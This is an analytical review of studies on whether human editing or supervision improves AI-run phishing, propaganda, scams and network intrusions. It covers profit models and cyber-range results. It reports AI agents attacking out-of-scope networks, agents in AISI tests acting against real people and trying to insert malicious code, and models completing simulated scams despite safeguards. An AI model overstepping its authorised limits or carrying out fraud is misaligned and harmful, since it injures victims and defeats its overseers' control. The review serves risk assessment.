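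The survey recorded what participants said they would do, not whether they clicked. They knew that every email was simulated phishing, had no working link to click, and had to choose between opening the link, investigating, deleting and reporting. The survey is therefore better evidence about which details people find convincing than about how many would fall for the emails.

The participants' explanations show that a detail can make an email less convincing. Francia and colleagues sorted 701 written answers by theme and noted whether each theme made the email more or less convincing. Of the 329 comments about personal relevance, 220 were favourable and 109 unfavourable. The unfavourable ones often concerned wrong or vague details. One participant's email mentioned lesson plans, which were not part of the job, and another's mentioned a team that did not exist at that workplace. Because the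 participants had supplied the facts themselves, the model had probably invented many of the wrong details to fill out its stories.

A person checking the email for the attacker could catch some of these mistakes, such as a profile that mixes up two people or a story that contradicts the target's own web page. But an outsider often can't know whether someone writes lesson plans or whether an organisation has a particular team, so even thorough human checking can't remove every factual error that the target would spot at once.

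The survey also suggests that wording may still matter. Tone, clarity and formatting came up in 46% of the answers, as often as personal relevance did. Comments on style were almost evenly divided, with 152 favourable and 174 unfavourable. They often depended on what was normal in the participant's workplace, so the same style could seem natural to one person and false to another. Minor edits could therefore matter to individual recipients but have almost no average effect, if an editor who doesn't know the workplace improves some emails and worsens others.

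Minor edits could not have answered other objections, because doing so would have meant planning a different attack. Of the 62 comments about the communication channel, 58 were unfavourable, usually because the participant would have expected such a message to arrive some other way. Of the 161 comments about what the email asked the person to do, 123 were unfavourable.

The survey and the field experiment seem to conflict on whether more information helps. In the survey, each participant rated emails at every level of information, and the extra facts were short, relevant and supplied by that participant. In the field experiment, the extra information came from automated web searches, and the long and short profiles belonged to different employees. A few accurate facts may help even if a long, unreliable profile does not. If so, the useful human work is selecting and verifying facts, which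 the editors in the 2024 trial rarely had to do.

### What selection and better instructions did for propaganda

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test of what modest human work adds to AI-written text. The researchers surveyed 8,221 people in the United States in December 2021. They took six articles from covert propaganda campaigns probably linked to Iran or Russia, had OpenAI's GPT-3 write three articles on each topic, and measured how many readers agreed with the main claim.

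| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all outputs | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, after discarding those that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles, with better-written instructions | 46.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, with better-written instructions and the best of three outputs | 52.7% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |

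A person discarded only two of the 18 articles, because they missed the point, and changed no wording. This raised agreement by about two percentage points, similar to the gap between the edited and unedited phishing emails. If each article counts equally, the two discarded articles must have averaged about 27% agreement, barely more than among people who had read nothing. A small average gain can therefore come from a large gain in a few cases. The same could be true of phishing, where correcting an email about the wrong person might rarely be necessary but make a large difference when it is.

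The jump to 52.7% probably overstates what a propagandist could achieve by selecting articles. Goldstein and colleagues used the survey results to identify the best article on each topic, but someone choosing before publication would have to guess which one readers would find most persuasive. Picking the highest of three measured scores also tends to favor an article that scored well partly by chance, which inflates the average.

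People helped here by choosing among outputs and improving the instructions, as in the 2023 phishing study. Nobody rewrote GPT-3's finished articles, so this experiment doesn't measure the effect of minor edits either. GPT-3 was also much weaker than current models, which are less likely to miss the point of an article. The percentages don't carry over to phishing, because agreeing with a political claim differs from clicking a link, but rare failures would pull down the average there too.

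### When a person improves on the AI, and when they don't

Many other studies have tested whether people improve on an AI's work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, a person and an AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

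When the person was better at the task than the AI, the two together beat either alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, they did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

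One set of experiments in their review illustrates this. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people were right 55% of the time. Together they were right 69% of the time, so the people made the AI's results worse. When the task was identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81%, and together they scored 90%.

An editor of phishing emails must similarly choose whether to keep the AI's draft or overrule it. If this pattern holds, editing should help when the editor understands the target better than the AI does, as the researcher at TU Braunschweig seems to have done. It should help little or do harm when the AI is at least as good as the editor. The smaller trial's confidence interval includes negative effects, and these are plausible because human corrections do lower performance in some tasks.

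The evidence is less discouraging for writing than for choosing between fixed options. In tasks that involved creating something, humans and AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.19 standard deviations, but this estimate comes from only 34 effects, and its 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48. The average loss across all tasks may also depend on when the studies were done. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI systems, the review found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

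In their October 2026 update, which covers only generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues again found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Results were better when the person and the AI did different parts of a task, but the researchers treat that finding as exploratory because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. The finding would suggest that a person adds more by checking the target's identity than by going over the AI's sentences, but no phishing experiment has compared the two.

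The 2023 phishing study is a reason not to apply these averages too confidently. When all recipients are counted, the experts' rules did far better than GPT-4 alone, so by these averages the combination should have beaten both, but it did much worse than the experts' rules. The experts apparently had not rewritten GPT-4's text, so much of their knowledge may never have reached the email.

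## What does a person's involvement cost the attacker?

Checking and editing AI-written emails takes time, which limits how many people an attacker can reach. In a profit model that Heiding and colleagues built from their 2024 experiment, a phisher who lets the AI work alone earns more per hour than one who edits its emails, even though the edited emails got slightly more clicks. This ranking hardly depends on how much editing helps, because no improvement in the text could make up for the lost time. Automation's advantage shrinks when a scam needs human work after the click, but recent studies suggest that AI can now do much of that work too.

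*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, divides attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. Doubling the targets adds very little to the cost of a scalable attack, such as mass spam, while the cost of a non-scalable attack rises in proportion to their number. Any human effort on individual targets makes an attack non-scalable, and the article puts spear phishing that uses information about the target in this group. Full automation removes the work on each target, but an editor who reads every email brings some of it back.

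Taking the person out can therefore raise the risk by increasing the number of attacks, even if the success rate stays the same. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls this increase volume uplift. To calculate it, the paper multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attempts each one makes, then divides the result with AI by the result without it. The number of attacks generally rises in the paper's scenarios, although it falls in one espionage scenario.

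### The profit model

In the model, a phisher's expected profit from one message is the expected payoff minus labour and other costs:

*p* × *q* × *m* − *w* × *t* − *C*

As before, *p* is the probability of a click, *q* the conversion rate and *m* the money from a successful attack. The phisher's time is *t*, in hours, and *w* is the hourly wage the phisher could earn in an ordinary job. Other costs, such as fees for using AI models, are *C*. Dividing the result by *t* gives the profit per hour. (The journal version prints a minus sign before *C* in its cost formula, but its results treat *C* as a cost.)

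The researchers measured some of the inputs and assumed others. Researching and writing emails by hand for four targets took them about 34 minutes per target. For the human-in-the-loop group, the paper's text gives an average of 2 minutes 41 seconds per email (1:05 on the profile and 1:36 on the message), but the profit table gives 4:24. Even an email that needed no changes took an editor about a minute to check.

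The table assumes one minute of human time per message for the fully automated group, although the text says automation removes all manual time. The assumed payoff is $136 per successful attack. The table below uses the middle of three conversion rates, 2.35%, and two average hourly wages: $2.25 globally and $34.55 in the US.

| | Generic email | Human expert | Fully automated | Human-in-the-loop |
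|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 11.5% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Human time per message | 15 min | 30 min | 1 min | 4 min 24 s |
| Other costs per message | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Profit per hour, global wage | −$0.80 | $1.20 | $98.00 | $39.70 |
| Profit per hour, US wage | −$33.10 | −$31.10 | $65.70 | $7.40 |

Heiding and colleagues conclude that "the value of human skill reverses once AI is introduced". The expert's emails earn more per hour than the generic one when no AI is used, but a phisher who uses AI earns more by leaving the emails unedited. Full automation does better than the other techniques at every conversion rate and wage they tried, although at the lowest conversion rate and the US wage every technique loses money and full automation loses the least.

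The profits for the human-in-the-loop group don't follow from the other figures in the table. At 4:24 per message, the formula gives about $21 per hour at the global wage and a loss of about $11 at the US wage. At 2:41, it gives about $37 and $4, which is closer to the published figures. The researchers may have calculated an hourly profit for each email and then averaged the results, which would give more weight to emails they checked quickly. If this is an error, it makes editing look more profitable than it should.

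The comparison with manual phishing has a more serious problem. The model counts 15 minutes of labour for every generic email and 30 for every expert email, but in the experiment everyone in each of these groups received the same text. Half an hour of writing spread over 24 recipients is 75 seconds each. A phisher who writes one generic email and sends it to thousands of people spends almost no time per recipient, so mass phishing could earn far more per hour than the table shows. Human skill may not have raised hourly profits before AI either. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between edited and unedited AI emails.

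The table also leaves out the 260 hours spent building the tool, which the researchers value at $16,120. They calculate that, at the global wage, a fully automated campaign needs 2,832 targets to recover this cost at the highest conversion rate, 9,878 at the middle one and 45,860 at the lowest. They also say that automation becomes more profitable than expert-written emails at around 5,000 targets, whatever the conversion rate, but their own inputs give a figure of roughly 15,500. An attacker who reuses existing software would need fewer targets.

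### Sixty targets or sixty minutes

The value of editing depends on whether the attacker is short of targets or time. This example uses the published click-through rates and both published editing times.

| | Fully automated | Edited, 4:24 each | Edited, 2:41 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour for 60 targets | 1 hour | 4 h 24 min | 2 h 41 min |
| Clicks from 60 targets | 32.3 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Messages in one hour | 60 | 13.6 | 22.4 |
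| Clicks from one hour | 32.3 | 7.6 | 12.5 |

Editing adds about one click when the attacker targets a fixed list of 60 people. Per hour of labour, however, the automated system gets about four times as many clicks as the edited one, or 2.6 times as many with the shorter editing time.

The experiment was too small to show how much editing raises the click-through rate, but even if every recipient of an edited email clicked, an hour's work would bring in at most 22 clicks, compared with 32 from the automated system. The result depends much more on the assumption that each automated message takes a minute of human time. If the true figure is a few seconds, the gap is far wider, and the attacker runs out of targets or money before running out of time.

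Even a large human advantage in click-through rate can disappear when measured in clicks per hour. In the field experiment at TU Braunschweig, a researcher spent seven minutes on each email and got more than double the AI's click-through rate, which is about two clicks per hour. At one minute per message, the AI would get about six clicks per hour.

Profit per hour is the right measure only if the attacker can always find more targets to fill the time saved. An attacker with only 60 people to target gains from editing if the extra clicks are worth more than the extra labour. At the middle conversion rate, a click is worth $3.20 on average, so editing brings in about $4.20 more. At 4 minutes 24 seconds per message, editing takes an extra 3.4 hours, which costs about $7.70 at the global wage and $117 at the US wage. But at the highest conversion rate, the extra clicks are worth about $14, so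 an attacker paying the global wage would gain by editing.

Heiding and colleagues make an exception for single, targeted emails, such as the one sent in 2016 to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. They classify that attack as disruption, so a model based on money doesn't capture its value. The exception also applies to some financial targets. At the US wage, editing one email costs about $2 in extra time. If the edit raises the chance of a click by two percentage points, it pays for itself once a click is worth more than about $98. At the middle conversion rate, that means a payoff of about $4,200, and the researchers note that targeted corporate fraud can bring in more than $10,000. An attacker pursuing such a target has good reason to keep a person involved, even if the person adds little on average.

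### How far to trust the dollar figures

The conversion rate is the weakest input. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate for phishing, so they used rates from legitimate marketing: 0.6% for real estate, 7.9% for food and beverages, and a median of 2.35% across industries. They note that the true rate could be higher, because people who fall for the email may be easier to deceive again, or lower, because some people realise what is happening after they click. The model also applies the same rate to every kind of email, so it would leave out any benefit from more careful emails attracting people who were more likely to pay.

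The $136 payoff is an industry average that may describe few actual attacks, because individual payoffs range from almost nothing to millions of dollars. The payoff and the conversion rate both multiply the revenue from every technique, so changing them has a large effect on profits but little effect on how the two AI groups rank. The dollar amounts are therefore much less reliable than the ranking.

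The researchers warn that the large profits may last only until defenders adapt. They estimate that screening 1,000 emails with a language model costs between $3 and $9. Even at the lowest conversion rate, screening would pay for itself if at least 0.7% to 2.6% of emails were phishing, depending on the model, and they estimate that roughly 1% are. Better filters would cut the profits from both edited and unedited emails and could make smaller campaigns unprofitable.

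The example's most important omission for judging human involvement is the time needed to turn a click into money. The more human work follows each click, the less removing the editor matters. The automated system uses just under two minutes of human time per click, and the edited one uses almost eight. If every click then requires ten more minutes of human work, the totals become about 12 and 18 minutes, and automation's advantage falls from a factor of four to 1.5. If every click requires another hour, the advantage is only about 10%.

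### Labour after the first reply

Economists of cybercrime studied this later work long before language models could do it. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) examines scams that promise the victim a share of a fortune in return for an upfront payment. The first email costs almost nothing to send. Most of the work begins when someone replies, because the scammer then has to write to that person, and sometimes phone them, until they pay or give up. The time spent on people who never pay is wasted.

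Herley treats this as a problem of choosing targets. Let *d* be the share of people who would eventually pay, *G* the net gain from each of them and *C* the cost of pursuing someone who doesn't pay. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If 1% of people would pay, the scammer must gain at least 99 times the cost of a failed attempt from each payer to break even. When so few people would pay, the scammer needs a way to avoid the rest. Herley argues that an absurd story about Nigerian riches does this, since most people ignore it and those who answer are unusually likely to pay. A more believable story would attract more victims but also many more people who drop out late, and overall profit would fall.

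The cost of labour thus protects many people who could be deceived. Herley describes a related model, developed with Dinei Florêncio, in which an attacker who must make a profit on average ignores many potential victims. Cheaper conversations would weaken this protection. Suppose a successful scam brings in $1,980 and a failed conversation costs $20. Pursuing everyone loses money unless at least 1% of them send money. If a failed conversation costs $2, the required share falls to about 0.1%. The scammer could then use a more believable story and pursue more cautious people.

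Attackers also need a way to collect the money. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* explains that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover fraud. Thieves who steal bank passwords therefore need money mules, people who accept a stolen transfer, often unwittingly, and send it on in a form that banks can't reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so recruiting them limits how many stolen passwords a criminal can exploit. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) notes that stolen funds still commonly pass through mule accounts. If an attacker gets four times as many clicks but can't find more mules, the conversion rate will fall, whereas the profit model holds it constant.

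### Can AI take over the conversation?

Romance scams are a good test because they require so much conversation. Scammers spend weeks gaining someone's trust, then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked inside such operations, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims or built trust with them, mostly by following scripts. The other 13% handled management, technology, money laundering and the final step of taking victims' money.

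All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day. The workers used it mainly to polish and translate messages and to draft replies, so people were still involved. Gressel and colleagues heard of operations that automated first contact, but of none that had fully automated the trust-building stage. Insiders said the main reason was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to AI models.

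The researchers also tested whether an AI could build trust as well as a person. Over seven days, 22 volunteers each exchanged text messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

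The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who did the task as part of their normal work. An experienced scammer might do better. The volunteers had also agreed to chat with both partners for at least 15 minutes a day, and the AI and the people recommended different apps. Installing an app is a much smaller commitment than handing over savings. The trial still makes it hard to argue that building trust over several days requires a person. But it had no group of people working with the AI, so it can't show what an editor would have added.

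AI can also greatly increase the number of people one worker reaches. *Four days to make victims fall in love*, an Associated Press investigation (Kinetz, 2026), describes a man trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar. Using software built with American companies' AI models, he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in a month. That is more than 1,600 new people a day, so most probably received little more than an opening message. He was still involved in the conversations, but he could not have given each person much attention.

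The cost barrier that insiders described may already be disappearing. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) compared AI agents with scam-centre labour in a simulated online environment. Very small models could not run a romance scam on their own, and the most advanced models' safeguards held up. But medium-sized open models could do the work and cut the cost by more than 90%. The study appeared in December 2026, so it reflects newer and cheaper models than those the insiders knew. It measured costs in a simulation, not real victims' losses.

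Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, found even lower costs for a simpler scam, in which a seller offers a free item, collects a delivery fee and never delivers. Ten models each played the seller in 120 simulated conversations, and 61% of the 1,200 ended in payment, usually by the third exchange. Simulating both the seller and the buyer cost about 2.5 cents per payment. The fee was $70, or $35 if the buyer paid half in advance.

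The payment rate is weak evidence of how often real people would pay, because the buyers were AI models too, and Squire had designed them to be open to persuasion. When a model agreed to play the seller, the three more trusting types of buyer paid 87% to 92% of the time, but the most guarded type paid only 21% of the time. The low cost is more informative. Each conversation cost about 1.5 cents, so even if only one buyer in a hundred paid, the AI would cost about $1.50 per payment. Longer conversations with real people would cost more, but the cost could rise a lot before approaching $35. A working scam would also need to create accounts and move the money, which the experiment left out.

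The two studies differ on how well safeguards work. Francis and colleagues found that the most advanced models resisted running romance scams. In Squire's test, xAI's Grok 4.7 refused every conversation, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol Pro took payment in 90 of its 120 conversations and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 78. This may be because an advance-fee sale looks much like an ordinary sale. Criminals can also avoid safeguards altogether by using the medium-sized open models, so refusals by commercial models may not keep human labour necessary for long.

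AI-run conversations have also reached many real people. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, a news report from September 2026, cites Anthropic's finding that more than 4,700 AI personas had interacted with 25,000 people. These figures don't measure how many of those people paid, though.

The final stage of a romance scam may be the last to be automated. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers always passed a victim to senior specialists once they had gained the victim's trust, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work. The exception for high-value targets applies here too, since an hour of a specialist's time costs little compared with the tens of thousands of dollars a victim may lose. Automating the earlier stages could increase the demand for specialists, because more victims would reach them.

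Cheaper conversation also weakens scambaiting, the practice of posing as victims to waste scammers' time. Herley calculated that adding false victims could sharply reduce the number of real victims scammers find. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* models how automated scambaiting would fare as scammers adapt. A fake victim who keeps a human scammer busy for an hour wastes an hour of labour, but keeping an AI busy for that long may cost the operation only a few cents.

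## Does human help matter more when the AI is breaking into networks?

Human help seems to add more to an AI-run network intrusion than to an AI-written phishing email, at least when the AI is a mid-range model. In November 2026, Yu and colleagues reported that 13 of 20 testers working with an AI agent reached the internal machines of a test network, while the same agent failed in its only run alone. The strongest models of 2026 need less help, and some can now complete long attacks on undefended test networks without human direction.

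### Each step depends on the last

Each phishing email is a separate attempt, so if editing one raises its chance of a click by three percentage points, the next email is no more likely to get a click. In an intrusion, an attacker who can't get past one step never reaches the later ones.

If an operation has *n* steps and the attacker completes each one with probability *s*, the chance of completing them all is *s*ⁿ. With 32 steps, an agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time finishes the operation 19% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes 52% of the time, so a gain of three percentage points per step becomes a gain of 33 points overall. A single failure is less likely to end a real intrusion, because an attacker can often retry a step or find another route, but small improvements still add up, whether they come from a person or from a better model.

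A person helping with an intrusion also gets more feedback than someone editing an email. They see each step succeed or fail and can respond, while the editor has to guess how the recipient will react.

### Forty testers and one test network

Yu and colleagues matched 40 people into 20 pairs, mainly by penetration testing experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI agent. The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The other person could not use any language model.

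Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of the network. Testers could reach its outer zone directly, but they had to break into that zone before they could reach three internal networks behind a firewall. They knew one entry address and which parts of the network they had permission to attack. The researchers also ran the same agent once without human guidance.

Experts scored every weakness a tester demonstrated, from 1 point for information with no proven harm to 8 points for complete control of a machine.

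| | Testers alone (*H*) | Testers with the agent (*B*) | Agent alone (*A*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Mean number of weaknesses | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Runs that reached internal machines | 3 of 20 (15%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 0 of 1 |
| Mean number of out-of-scope actions | 0.4 | 25 | 73 |

What the person added to the AI, *B* − *A*, depends on the measure. The agent alone scored about ten points more than the average tester who had its help, but the assisted testers did better at reaching internal machines. Weaknesses earn points wherever they are in the network, and the agent found 22 without ever getting past the outer zone. Internal access usually matters more for judging harm, because a criminal who wants a company's files or control of its systems generally has to get inside.

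Testers in both groups did much better if they got inside. Those who got in demonstrated weaknesses on about eight machines or services each, with or without the agent, while those who didn't averaged fewer than two. The agent therefore seems to have helped mainly by getting more people inside, although only three unassisted testers got in, too few for a firm comparison of how the two groups did once inside.

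The agent did not help with everything. A tester working without it got the highest score, 158, while the best assisted tester scored 135. The unassisted group also found 16 weaknesses that nobody in the assisted group found, 11 of them in the two most serious grades. Of the 13 assisted testers who reached internal machines, 12 first got in at the same point. Three unassisted testers reached internal machines, and two of them took a route that no assisted tester managed to use. People relying on the same AI may overlook the same opportunities, so a person with different ideas could be more useful than one who follows the agent's suggestions.

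### What the testers told the agent

The 20 assisted testers made 1,131 interventions. The table shows how often each kind occurred and how often the agent then changed direction, either by switching to another line of attack or by adding one.

| Kind of intervention | Number | Share of all interventions | Agent then changed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering: setting the target, method or next step | 544 | 48% | 45% |
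| Restraining: setting limits or stopping work | 243 | 21% | 46% |
| Informing: supplying facts or observations | 196 | 17% | 26% |
| Approving: accepting what the agent proposed | 193 | 17% | 16% |
| Checking: asking for information or verification | 146 | 13% | 18% |
| Correcting: pointing out an error | 40 | 4% | 20% |

The kinds overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

Steering can change what the agent attacks, and restraining can end a line of attack, so these interventions are more than minor edits. Correcting is the closest to the substantive corrections in the phishing experiments, but it was the rarest kind.

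A short instruction could decide whether the operation went any further. When one tester's agent reported that it had run out of options, the tester told it to search more widely, and it found a way into the internal networks. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped. In the case mentioned earlier, the agent reached internal machines after a tester moved it from one web application to another. The agent running alone kept working on the first application and never got inside.

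Testers who intervened more often tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match). This doesn't prove that intervening raised their scores, since a tester who gets further has more decisions to make. Extra computing may sometimes substitute for extra human attention. One tester scored 135 with 83 interventions, while another scored 126 with 27 but used about three times as much model input and output.

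The count of 1,131 interventions probably overstates how much human work a criminal would need. In 614 cases the agent had paused to wait for an answer, which an agent set up to run alone would not do. The total also includes 209 interventions, some of them among those 614, that came while the testers were organising results and writing reports for the network's owner, which a criminal would not need to do. In some cases, the testers also restrained the agent to keep it within the permitted parts of the network.

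Still, the median tester stepped in 44 times in eight hours, or about once every 11 minutes. That takes much more skilled time per target than editing an email, which takes a few minutes. This much human help makes sense for attacking a valuable network but not for attacking thousands of small ones.

People who do this work outside the experiment also report having to step in. Of the 159 AI users in the survey by Yu and colleagues, 86.8% said their tools still needed some human intervention. Most (69.2% of all users) had to step in at key decisions, and 17.6% had to do so frequently or continuously. Only 38.4% of those who answered thought AI could extend an attack after the first break-in with little or no human checking. The respondents volunteered through security communities, and nearly all had internet addresses in mainland China, so users elsewhere may have different tools and experiences.

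### When the agent goes beyond its limits

Testers with the agent were much more likely to attack parts of the network they had no permission to touch. Fifteen of the 20 did so at least once, compared with two of the 20 unassisted testers. The assisted group made 505 such attempts and the unassisted group made eight, but four assisted testers accounted for 87% of the 505. The agent made 73 when working alone. Human supervision did not reliably prevent these actions, and in one case it helped cause them. The agent listed a forbidden network among its options, the tester picked it, and the agent treated that choice as permission even after noting that the network was outside the original limits.

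A criminal isn't bound by authorisation, but may still want to stop an agent from doing something that attracts attention. Agents did this in July 2026 during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. They had open internet access, and the institute had switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a maintainer rejected it. Unusual data traffic alerted the institute's security team, which stopped the tests within about an hour.

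Those results aren't directly comparable with the testers' figures, because AISI counted actions on the live internet and some of its instructions wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. But an agent that attracts attention this way could expose a criminal operation, so the attacker has a reason to keep a person watching even if the agent doesn't need technical help.

### How much one autonomous run can show

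The evidence that the agent helped the testers is fairly strong. The assisted tester scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, and the 50-point gap in reaching internal machines has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24 to 76 points.

The evidence that the testers helped the agent is much weaker, because the agent ran alone only once. Even if it could reach the internal machines by itself 65% of the time, as often as the assisted testers did, a single run would fail about one time in three. The examples of testers rescuing a stalled agent suggest that they may have helped, but don't show how often the agent would have recovered by itself. Yu and colleagues would have needed something like 20 autonomous runs to measure that.

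They also used one network and one AI configuration. They chose the model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, partly because it would carry out authorised tests without frequent refusals, not because it was the strongest available. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a related model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, got less far in a simulated corporate attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models for such work. The comparison is indirect because the two DeepSeek models differ, but it suggests that a DeepSeek agent's failure is weak evidence of what a leading model could do alone.

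### Contests where the AI did better alone

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, February 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It examined a 24-hour university capture-the-flag contest, in which competitors solve security puzzles to recover hidden pieces of text. The contest had 17 newly written puzzles and 95 participants, 41 of whom joined the study and could use an AI chat assistant that the researchers provided. The researchers also gave the puzzles to 12 fully autonomous agents, made by combining four agent designs with three Claude models.

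The best agent earned 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It used about a fifth of the human teams' cumulative time and cost $96.32 to run. Tang and colleagues found that people often held the assistant back by giving it vague instructions or leaving out information it needed. An agent that writes its own instructions and runs its own tools avoids this problem.

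Second place may overstate the AI's ability somewhat. It was the best of 12 results, and the competition was not very experienced. Of the 41 participants in the study, 34 were undergraduates and 17 had never entered such a contest. The puzzles were also separate, so an agent that failed one lost only that puzzle's points. The point scores in the penetration-testing trial were similar in that respect, and there the agent alone also beat the average assisted tester. Neither result shows whether an agent can keep a long operation going when failure at one step blocks the next. Even in the contest, agents struggled with some puzzles that people found manageable but that required a lot of interaction with a running system. Tang and colleagues suggest letting the agent do most of the work while people steer and check it only occasionally.

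The person's skill probably matters too. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in another contest. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), AI brought sizeable gains for experienced teams but weaker results for less skilled ones. Teams probably chose whether to use AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern fits the broader research on human-AI teamwork, in which people improve on the AI's work mainly when they have more expertise in the task than the AI.

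Two studies by the research organisation RAND suggest how quickly an unskilled person's contribution can become unnecessary. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 157 participants tried to complete three attacks from start to finish, about half of them with access to AI models from 2025. AI access made no statistically significant difference in most comparisons, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without it.

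Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code running two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no real security knowledge, and people intervened only when a process froze. The second study also used better models and an agent instead of a chatbot, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the person. But the task left to people was simple enough that software could probably do it.

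### What the strongest models do alone

The best evidence on long attacks comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks where researchers can safely observe an intrusion. One of the UK institute's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to part of the network and has to move through four sections, a barrier much like the one that stopped the lone agent in the penetration-testing trial.

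In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that an Anthropic model had become the first to complete this range unaided. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May, a newer version of that model had also completed "Cooling Tower", a second range, built around industrial equipment. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, later tested GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage attack scenarios, and published the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

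| Test | Model working alone | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% on average |
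| CyScenarioBench | GPT-6 Astra | 59% on average |

With only ten attempts per model, the rise from three completions to six could be due to chance. The overall improvement is much clearer. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten CyScenarioBench scenarios.

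Shorter tasks show the same trend. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks leading models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Length here means the time an expert would need. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

Developers' own results for later models are consistent with continued progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the technical document published with the model, Anthropic reports that it matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. Many of the tests named there involve finding and exploiting individual flaws, not completing a long operation. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it did not train the model specifically for cyber tasks. Opus 5 still outperformed Opus 4.8 on them, though it did not outperform Mythos 5. General improvements in AI can therefore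 reduce the need for human help even when a developer isn't trying to make a model better at hacking.

The gap that a person filled in the penetration-testing trial is therefore probably closing. How far it has closed is uncertain, because none of these range tests included people working with the same model. If a model finishes six attempts out of ten, a person might help it finish some of the other four, but nobody has measured how many.

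An attacker could also make up for failures by trying again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83% chance that at least one works. A long run on the institute's range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, according to AISI, and about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. At these prices, repeated attempts may be cheaper than paying a skilled person to supervise one.

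Repeated attempts are less useful when a failure alerts defenders. AISI's ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), which tested leading systems on another set of simulated networks, also found that they could complete parts of realistic attacks but not yet reliably carry them out from start to finish.

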